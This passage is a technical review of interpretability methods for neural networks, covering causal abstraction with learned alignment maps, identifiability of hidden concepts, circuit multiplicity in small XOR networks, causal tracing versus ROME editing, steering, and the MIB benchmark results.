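The network has already finished the addition at this layer, and nothing later uses h₂. No rotation can make the layer fit the hypothesis that it holds S = x + y separately from z. A researcher who may use any reversible map can make it fit as follows:

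1. She gives each natural activation a code with two coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input. The input (1, 2, 3) produces the activation (6, 123), which gets the code (123, 123). The input (4, 5, 9) produces (18, 459), which gets (459, 459).
2. She declares that the first coordinate represents S. Swapping it from (4, 5, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives the code (459, 123).
3. No input produces this code, so she can choose which activation it stands for. She reads both inputs from the code, calculates 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and chooses (12, 459123). The long second number keeps this activation different from all the others, so the map remains reversible.
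4. The network outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

If the hypothesis were S = y + z, she would calculate 1 + 5 + 9 and choose (15, 459123) instead. Either way, the map runs the algorithm and writes the answer into h₁, so the network only has to pass it on.

The example also shows why the theorem requires the network to solve the task. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its own answer, so that answer must be right. A test that swaps between different inputs might not show whether the network's own answers are right. If h₁ were 0 on every input, the network would get every sum wrong, but the same kind of map could still make it output 12 after the swap.

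### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps as in DAS, but used a reversible neural network instead of a rotation. They started with the first task used to test DAS, which involves equality between two pairs of objects. In a trained network, rotations fitted the natural two-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while the more powerful map scored nearly perfectly in every layer. In a network with random weights, the best of five runs reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

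They then tested indirect object identification in the Pythia language models. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Of the four sizes they tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the powerful map scored 100% in untrained copies of all four. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. A rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

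Another experiment had a known right answer. Suppose p, q and r record whether each of three pairs matches. The formulas (p AND q) OR (q AND r) and q AND (p OR r) always agree, but they use different intermediate values. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, and then tested both formulas on each network's second layer:

| Map | Network trained on the first formula | Network trained on the second formula |
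|---|---|---|
| Rotation, right formula | About 100% | About 100% |
| Rotation, wrong formula | About 75% | About 65% |
| Powerful map | Almost no difference between formulas | About 100% for both formulas |

This is stronger evidence against powerful maps than the results on untrained networks are, because it shows that the maps fail at the task researchers want to use them for. With rotations, the right formula scored higher both times, but the wrong one still scored well above 50%, the score a location with no effect would have had on these swaps.

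The powerful maps failed to fit one algorithm for the task with two pairs, which stores the first object and does all the rest in one step. The map scored near 50% on new swaps, and below 55% even on the 1.28 million swaps used for training. With only 1,000 training swaps, it scored over 99% on them, so it could memorize a small set but not learn a rule. For any algorithm and any network, a map that fits them exists in principle, but researchers can only sometimes train one.

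### Ways to restrict the map

Researchers usually restrict the alignment to linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation can mix neurons together, but it can't look up two inputs and calculate an answer. We also have reason to expect linear representations, because attention heads and MLPs multiply their inputs by a matrix, so they can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. But a linear search will miss variables that a network stores in other ways. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can use a vector's direction to represent a symbol and its length to represent the symbol's position.

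Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models. Sutter and colleagues cite days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, as evidence of nonlinear representation. Geiger and colleagues count such cases as linear features with more than one dimension, and say that nobody has found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A circle fits in a two-dimensional subspace, so an intervention that uses a rotation can swap the whole circle. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, but a search limited to linear maps cannot rule out nonlinear variables.

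A researcher could instead prefer simple maps and report how accuracy rises with complexity. The less a map can compute, the more of the computation must happen in the network. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached 100% accuracy only later in the model's training, which suggests that the relevant information had become easier to use. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a five-point gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from activations. They proposed several measures of complexity but, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled the argument.

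Requiring *generalization to unseen inputs* guards against memorization. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the powerful map still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. This restriction requires more varied data, and it may reject a variable that the network uses only on a narrow range of inputs.

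Testing on new inputs is not enough if the map has learned a general rule. In the task with two pairs, the objects were random vectors, so nearly every test object was new. The powerful map still scored over 80% in an untrained network, presumably because it had learned to compare vectors itself.

The remaining check is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If it succeeds equally well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence of a learned algorithm. This check requires only computing time, but it can't identify the right algorithm among several that fit the trained network better than the random one. We also can't simply subtract the random network's score. That score measures how much the map can do with an untrained network's activations, and the map may be able to do more or less with a trained network's. The two smaller Pythia models, for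 example, scored lower after training than before it, perhaps because training had made information about the input harder to recover.

### What an explanation needs besides a mapping

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and call it an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones. Their principle of "no computation without abstraction" makes causal abstraction necessary for running an algorithm. They are inclined to call it sufficient too, because the map shows how to control the network through meaningful variables. On an interventionist account like Woodward's, a good causal explanation provides this kind of control. They suggest that the theorem is good news, since it guarantees that such control is possible whenever a network solves the task.

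This is hard to accept for the network that adds digits. The researcher can control its output, but only because her map calculates 12. She could have written 12 into h₁ without any hypothesis about S.

Geiger and colleagues give an example that raises a similar doubt. A four-input circuit solves the equality task with two pairs. One part checks whether the first two inputs are equal, but nothing uses the result. Another part computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. With a suitable translation, this circuit counts as running the two-step algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results. But to "set" the first check, a researcher has to replace the rule the other part uses to compute the answer.

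They attribute the reluctance to call this the same algorithm to what people want from explanations. If the only aim is to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, they see little more to ask for. But we usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't tested. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If we explain this by saying that she checks each pair and then compares the results, we would expect her to succeed with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. That prediction depends on arrows going through the same process as faces, and a contrived mapping gives us no reason to think they do.

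Linear maps have a better justification than convenience if they pick out the variables that a network's own later steps use. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help to predict how language models behave on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. But the restriction to linear maps then rests on an empirical assumption that may fail for some networks. Relying on this assumption also means accepting Sutter and colleagues' main point, that the definition of causal abstraction does not separate good explanations from bad ones by itself.

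### Inputs that always vary together

Even with the simplest map, a high-level model can agree with the network and still be wrong about what causes the output. An online forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. In a simple version, the network computes h = x₁ and outputs h, while the high-level model computes H = x₂ and outputs H. If the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two agree on every input and every intervention on h. But the high-level model's output depends on x₂ instead of x₁, so it gives the wrong answer on (0, 1).

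One commenter suggested attaching the condition x₁ = x₂ to the explanation, because explanations of typical behaviour are useful even if they fail on unusual inputs. The post's author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. Another commenter pointed out that for any finite set of tests, we can build a second model that behaves the same on those tests but differently on other inputs. We therefore have to assume something about untested inputs.

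The author considers the puzzle a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction, but in this case one run on (0, 1) would settle the question. In practice, researchers who build prompts from templates may not notice which features always occur together. Wang and colleagues avoided one such confusion in the IOI circuit by separating the repeated name from its position.

### What to ask of a high score

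Before accepting that a network runs an algorithm because a learned map scored 95%, a reader should ask for:

- the type and size of the map, and the scores of simpler maps at the same location;
- the score of the same search on a network with random weights, and on the swaps that should change the answer;
- the scores of rival algorithms, preferably with a test of whether this kind of map can identify the right one in a network trained to use it;
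- results on new names, objects and templates, and not only on new combinations of old ones;
- the range of inputs that the claim covers, and any features that never varied separately within it;
- the network's own accuracy on the task. If the swaps succeed more often than the network does unaided, the map may be doing part of the work.

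## Asking whether another explanation fits equally well

Comparing a few algorithms shows which fits a network best, but an algorithm nobody tried might fit just as well. Statisticians face the same problem whenever a model contains hidden quantities. They call a quantity *identifiable* if different values always predict different data. If two values predict the same data, no amount of data can show which is right.

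Suppose two hidden sources of sound, s₁ and s₂, are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Two microphones record x₁ = 5s₁ and x₂ = 5s₂. An analyst who has only the recordings might propose different sources:

- t₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂
- t₂ = −0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂

These are the original sources rotated by about 53°. Each has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. They are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance means they are independent too. On this account, x₁ = 3t₁ − 4t₂ and x₂ = 4t₁ + 3t₂, so each microphone picks up both sources instead of one. The two accounts predict the same recordings.

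Any other angle would work equally well, because the probability of a pair (s₁, s₂) depends only on s₁² + s₂², which a rotation doesn't change. We can therefore identify that sum but not the axes.

The Gaussian shape hides the axes here. If each source were 1 or −1 with equal probability, t₁ = 1.4 would occur only with t₂ = −0.2, so the rotated sources would not be independent and the analyst could reject them. *Independent component analysis* uses this dependence to separate linear mixtures. It recovers the sources up to their order and scale. The scale remains unknown because a loud source recorded faintly sounds the same as a faint source recorded loudly.

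### Recovering hidden causes

Most research on causality starts with a list of variables, as the PC algorithm does. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) ask where that list should come from. They define *causal representation learning* as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. For example, a camera records pixels, but the causes of the picture are objects, lighting and the direction of view. Schölkopf had also worked with Rubenstein and colleagues on exact transformations, which are part of the theory of causal abstraction.

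Independence is not always the right criterion for finding such variables. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a knife and fork, which tend to appear together although we would want to represent them separately. Even when the hidden variables are independent, the method that works for linear mixtures fails if the mixing can be nonlinear. For example, if we take two independent standard Gaussian sources and rotate each point (s₁, s₂) by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, we get two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian, but each one mixes both original sources. The same problem arises for other continuous sources, because we can convert each one to a Gaussian, apply the rotation and convert them back.

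Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved results of this kind. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues cite both for the conclusion that nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without additional structure. They apply the same reasoning to autoencoders, which are networks that encode data and then reconstruct it. If one autoencoder represents speech and music in separate dimensions, another can blend them in its code, undo the blending when it reconstructs the sound, and have the same reconstruction error.

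Researchers have therefore looked for extra evidence or assumptions that would rule out the blended versions. The microphones show how three of these work.

| Extra evidence | Effect in the example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on single hidden variables | Silencing s₁ silences the first microphone, but silencing t₁ would silence neither | Something must change one hidden variable at a time |
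| Changing conditions | If the variance of s₁ rises to 4, t₁ and t₂ become correlated | The sources must stay independent and the mixing must stay the same |
| Paired samples with sparse changes | If only s₁ changes, by 5, then t₁ changes by 3 and t₂ by −4 | Few variables may change in each pair, and no two may always change together |

In the last row, the analyst prefers the explanation in which fewer variables change. Many theorems combine several kinds of evidence, but none shows how to recover a distinction that never appears in the data. If every text that becomes more cheerful also changes topic, no method can separate mood from topic without another assumption.

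### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, took the question to interpretability. They asked whether the usual tests of a circuit or an algorithm leave only one explanation standing. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They searched in both of the ways that researchers normally work:

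- *Circuit first.* They ran each part of the network by itself, with everything else deleted, and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average there were 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
- *Algorithm first.* They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and each algorithm had at least one.

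A single neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as true, and AND if we set the cut-off at 1.5. Méloux and colleagues kept only readings that were consistent from one layer to the next, and counted two readings as one if they differed only in which label meant true.

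They then varied the size of the hidden layers and the gate the network had to learn. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one reading. The reading counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

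The totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so the tests can rule out very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop after four gates. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, which may reduce the number further, but it also has far more parts that could form alternative explanations.

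Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate the circuits of a large network, but they trained a bigger network than their earlier ones to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large networks. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

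Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in these experiments, because several equally sparse explanations could remain. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They hope that stricter criteria from causal abstraction will help, particularly a requirement to justify what an explanation leaves out. Such a requirement would exclude some circuits, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem about powerful alignment maps shows that causal abstraction also needs restrictions.

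### Guarantees for language models

A few researchers have tried to prove that a method will find the right concepts in a language model's activations. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) define a concept as a direction in a hidden representation. They imagine a large collection of data, such as pictures of objects, and smaller collections filtered by concept, such as pictures of dark red objects.

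They prove that n concepts are identifiable from about n + 2 datasets, one unfiltered and the rest filtered. Five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional representation would therefore need seven datasets. They estimate that earlier theorems would need about 1,000, because those aimed to recover the whole representation. Each concept's value is identifiable up to a shift and a change of scale. The result requires, among other things, that the filtering errors are Gaussian and that for any two concepts, some dataset filters for the first but not the second.

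Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem only on artificial data, with two to four concepts. The average correlation between the learned values and the true ones was between 0.86 and 0.98. For LLaMA, they assumed, without proving it, that the model represents truth along a direction. They used this assumption to explain why adding a "truth" vector to the activations makes answers more truthful, and to design a variant that adapts the vector to each question. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was 25.7% without intervention, 28.8% with the best earlier version and 29.5% with theirs. The new version also disturbed the model's other predictions more. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and it provides no evidence that the theorem's conditions hold in LLaMA.

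*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) relies on paired samples. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes single activations, while a sparse shift autoencoder encodes the difference between the activations for two texts. For "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", the difference should involve only attractiveness, colour and texture, since both frames are round.

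If c is the list of concepts in a text and z is the activation, the method assumes z = Ac for some fixed matrix A. The difference between two activations is then

δz = A_V δc

where δc lists the changes in the concepts that can vary, and A_V contains the columns of A for those concepts. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct δz from a code with as few nonzero entries as possible. As with the microphones, blending two concepts makes the code less sparse, so the best code gives each concept its own entry. The theorem guarantees that this code equals δc up to order and scale, given three further conditions:

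- The concepts that vary have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- No concept's change is always a fixed weighted sum of the changes in the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.
- For every concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in each of the others.

The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary and how many change in an average pair. Nobody knows these numbers for ordinary text, so in the experiments the code was as large as the activation. The table compares the results on Gemma-2-2B with those of a sparse autoencoder that other researchers trained on far more data. A score of 1 means the learned dimensions match the labelled concepts perfectly.

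| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Probe trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, partly artificial | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The new method did best on concepts that tend to occur together, where its theory predicts an advantage. On the four real datasets, its lead over the ordinary autoencoder was smaller, and a probe with access to the labels scored higher than the new method on all four. The comparison with the probe is uneven because the new method is designed to work without labels. But it suggests that a researcher who already knows which concept she wants, and has examples of it, may gain little from the guarantee.

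### Why few researchers use these results

Few papers make this connection. *Position* lists six that develop conditions for identifying concepts in this setting. One of them is *Causal Abstraction*, and at least two share an author with *Position*. *All or None* (2024) and *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) also cite Rajendran and colleagues.

One likely reason is that causal representation learning was designed for a harder problem. Its theorems are about recovering variables that nobody can see or set, while a researcher can read and overwrite every activation in a network. A claim about what happens when she patches head 9.6 involves no hidden variables. The theorems become relevant when she claims that a direction represents honesty, or that a circuit is the only one that produces a behaviour.

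Those claims also face the difficulty that nobody has a list of true concepts to recover. The theorems assume that a fixed set of hidden variables generated the data, but no such set produced the text on the internet. Joshi and colleagues answer in *Position* that we should understand identifiability relative to the available interactions. A magnetized iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a theorem can describe which distinctions a given set of texts and interventions can reveal, without assuming that the concepts existed beforehand. This reading is sensible, but it weakens the guarantee, because the method then recovers whatever varied separately in the data, which may not be anything people have a word for.

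The assumptions are also hard to check. To confirm that no two concepts always change together, a researcher would have to know which concepts changed in each pair of texts, which is what she wanted to learn from the method. She can test whether particular concepts are linear, but not whether all of them are. A guarantee that depends on untested assumptions may seem little better than a good experimental result.

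Many practitioners care more about whether an explanation is useful than whether it is unique. According to *Position*, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would advance their ultimate goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. Researchers have made models refuse requests using directions in activation space, and improved grandmasters' play using concepts taken from a chess program, without proving that the directions or concepts were unique. Méloux and colleagues treat this attitude as a reasonable option. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

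Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of tests often doesn't carry over to new cases. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. A successful test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same test and then fail in use. They argue that researchers can use identifiability theory to work out which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if it is false. The standard they set depends on the purpose. Editing a single fact may require finding each concept separately, while steering may need only the subspace that a group of related concepts shares.

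The pragmatists can accept most of this. Someone who only wants to know the combined energy of the two sound sources gets the right answer from either account of the microphones, so proving which one is correct would be wasted effort. She does need the right axes to silence one source and keep the other, but a pragmatist would discover that by trying it, without any theorem. The experiments with sparse shift autoencoders also give the pragmatists some support. When Joshi and Dittadi's group made the code larger than the theory allows, it matched the true concepts substantially less well, but steering became more accurate.

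The case for the theory is stronger when researchers cannot run the test that matters, for example because they do not know what inputs a model will receive after release. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict failures. To get some of the theory's benefit now, a researcher can look for a second explanation that passes her tests as well as the first, then try an input or intervention for which the two predict different results.

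## Judging whether causal methods improved on plain ablation

Ablation is easy to run, while the causal methods need matched prompts, a high-level model or a learned rotation. Five questions help to decide whether the extra work makes a localization claim more rigorous:

1. *Definition*: does the claim specify a quantity that another researcher could compute?
2. *Comparison*: does it state which activation the researcher compared with the normal one?
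3. *Failure*: could the experiment have produced a result that counted against it?
4. *Replication*: do other researchers get the same result with new prompts or a related method?
5. *Prediction*: does it correctly predict the effects of new interventions?

### One attention head, described twice

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover in the IOI circuit. An ablation study might report: "Replacing the output of head 9.9 with zeros lowers the logit difference, so this head is responsible for IOI."

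A causal study could report: "We paired 1,000 IOI prompts with three-name prompts. Restoring the clean activation of head 9.9 in the counterfactual run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Inserting its counterfactual activation into the clean run lowers the difference by 0.294. The head copies the name it attends to."

| | Ablation claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A drop in the logit difference | Pure and total indirect effects, each with a formula |
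| Comparison | Normal output against zeros | Output on one prompt against output on a matched prompt |
| Failure | No drop | No effect in either direction, or a head that does not copy names |
| Replication | May fail with another replacement value | May fail with another kind of counterfactual prompt |
| Prediction | Removing the head will do damage on similar prompts | Inserting its activation from a sentence about Alice will make "Alice" more likely |

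The gap between 2.575 and 0.294 also warns of backup heads, which a single ablation score would not.

But not all of the causal study's advantages come from causal theory. Wang and colleagues supported the copying claim with a correlation, above 0.81 on 500 prompts, between how much a name mover attends to a name and how much it raises that name's logit. Ablation was enough to reveal the backup heads. An ablation study that states its replacement value, prompts and metric would also pass the first two tests.

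The last row shows the lasting difference. Zeros carry no information about any particular name, so the ablation claim lets a researcher predict only that the model will perform worse. An activation from another prompt can carry information about a specific name, so a researcher can predict which wrong answer the model will give.

### Tracing facts to a layer

The best-known test of whether a localization claim predicts new interventions concerns factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. This recovery is the activation's pure indirect effect. Over 1,000 facts, the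 noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the subject's last token, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6, and restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while holding the MLPs at that token at their noisy values, a path-specific test for which they cite Pearl's 2001 paper. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing attention made no similar difference. These results suggest that the lower layers' effect depends on computation in the middle MLPs.

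They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the subject's last token. To test this, they developed ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one matrix W in one MLP:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the vector that represents the subject inside the MLP, and C summarizes the vectors that usually occur there, which helps minimize the edit's effect on other facts. Λ is a vector chosen to make W_new k equal the output that produces the new fact. On a standard set of 10,000 editing problems, ROME produced the desired answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited prompt was not strong evidence for the theory behind ROME. Meng and colleagues put more weight on whether an edit also worked on paraphrases and left other facts unchanged.

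### Whether the trace predicts the edit

If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They edited each fact at nine different layers. For each edit, they compared two numbers:

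- the *tracing effect*, which is the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers;
- the *rewrite score*, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

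ROME may have been too successful for this to be a fair test. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among the others for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset. They also found it when they located facts by setting activations to zero, so plain ablation predicted edit success no better than causal tracing did.

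They then tried to make editing more like tracing. Erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it did not restore the connection. The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly what tracing does. Even then, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing measure different things, and do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. These locations may differ because an edit in one layer may override information that other layers have added to the residual stream.

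The original hypothesis partly allows for this, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. That would explain successful edits throughout the middle layers, but not at layer 1 or layer 25. One prediction from tracing was also useful, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

The reply defends tracing as a description of the model's ordinary computation. But it also means that ROME's success cannot confirm that description, although ROME was developed partly to do so. Hase and colleagues accept this and extend it to other studies that use edits to check localization claims.

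The edits may not change what we would ordinarily call knowledge, either. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that ROME scored much lower when they tested whether an edit also held in reverse or with synonyms. They describe the results as "at-times brittle patterns of token expression". They also found that many causal traces of facts lack the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported.

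### Edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared edits at the supposed location of a concept with edits at random locations. They began with earlier researchers' claim that a few attention heads in Alpaca-7B represent truthfulness. Those researchers had trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads and selected the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. Adding a "truthful" direction to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful.

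The claim held up at first, when Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads and found that the selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the probes had influenced both the choice of heads and the direction added to them, so a random head might have done badly only because the method found a poor direction for it.

They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and false answers. Trained edits at the selected heads worked about as well as trained edits at every head, but in many cases trained edits at random heads did too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were as effective as training all of them, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

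The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and its edits are more flexible than activation patches. A patch inserts a value the network computed, while these edits have parameters fitted to produce the desired behaviour. The edits are also not entirely local, because in the formula for a single-head edit, the change enters through the chosen head but its size depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The result therefore weakens claims based on trained edits more than it weakens the claim about head 9.9. Distributed alignment search falls between the two methods, because it inserts values the network computed, but along a learned direction.

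Wang and Veitch point out that "localization" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that some edit at this location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit trivially proves. The strongest is that no other location would work. They acknowledge that there may be useful meanings in between, but they see none that would apply to a location that is no better than a random one.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used patching to test whether successful steering recreates the state that a model naturally uses for a task. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its output in some direction. They tested one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. Transplanting the natural activation at a single layer produced less than 2% of the gain from patching all the remaining layers. The steering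 vectors produced 54% and 82% of that gain, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change. When scaled down to the natural size, they were about as ineffective as the transplant.

In a positive case from the same study, Shih and colleagues trained a model to write out the intermediate states of a simple task and found that it then applied its next operation to whatever value they inserted. Comparing an edit with natural activations can therefore show whether the edit changes the value a model computes with or only shifts its output.

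### A common benchmark

Researchers had usually tested each new method on their own choice of tasks and metrics. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with fixed models, tasks and counterfactual prompts. One part covers methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the network's connections, and the benchmark then tests circuits of many sizes. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

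f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where ∅ is the network with everything ablated. One of the benchmark's two measures is the average distance between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. The other is the average of f itself, which rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model.

The table shows the distance for IOI in two models. The last column shows how well each method separated a known circuit's connections from the rest, in a model trained to contain that circuit. In that column, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing.

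| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes, which use no interventions | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) with mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP with counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
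| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall. Methods based on interventions usually beat information flow routes, which measure only how similar one component's output is to another's input. This is good evidence that intervening on a network works better than only observing it.

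The evidence that counterfactual values are better than the mean is weaker. On GPT-2 small, using counterfactual values instead of the mean lowered the distance from 0.29 to 0.03. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to score the circuits, so it favours methods that search with them, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. On the known circuit, where the score does not depend on any replacement value, the mean did slightly better.

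Patching every connection separately was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. It is so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it. They also note that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The other part of the benchmark covers methods for finding a variable from a high-level model. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, for three variables: the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, a city's continent, and whether to carry a one when adding two numbers.

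| What the researchers swapped | Answer position | Continent | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 68% | 47% |
| Selected principal components | 53% | 62% | 37% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 64% | 38% |
| The whole activation | 46% | 53% | 35% |

The last row is plain activation patching, which moves every variable at once. It can still do well in a favourable layer, and it sometimes reached 100% for the answer. DAS did best on most variables, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its features from the high-level model, using the same measure that the benchmark reports. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons, although researchers designed them to be more meaningful units.

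The results for the carried one in addition are the most useful for judging whether claims that a model represents a variable can fail. People learn to add by carrying the one, so it is natural to hypothesize that models do too, yet every method scored at chance in Gemma-2 2B and showed only faint signs of success in Llama. This failure doesn't prove that the variable is absent, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may represent it nonlinearly.

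They also replicated part of the IOI study, in which Wang and colleagues found that the four S-inhibition heads carry separate signals for the repeated name and its position. In the benchmark's search over whole heads, heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 best fitted the position signal, and head 8.10 best fitted the name signal. Learned features within the heads fitted both signals better than whole heads did.

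When other teams tried to beat these results, the best method depended on the measure (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores from several circuit-finding methods, which raised average faithfulness on GPT-2 small's IOI task from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose effects changed sign when they resampled the prompts. Their circuits usually matched the full model about as well as the best earlier ones, but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

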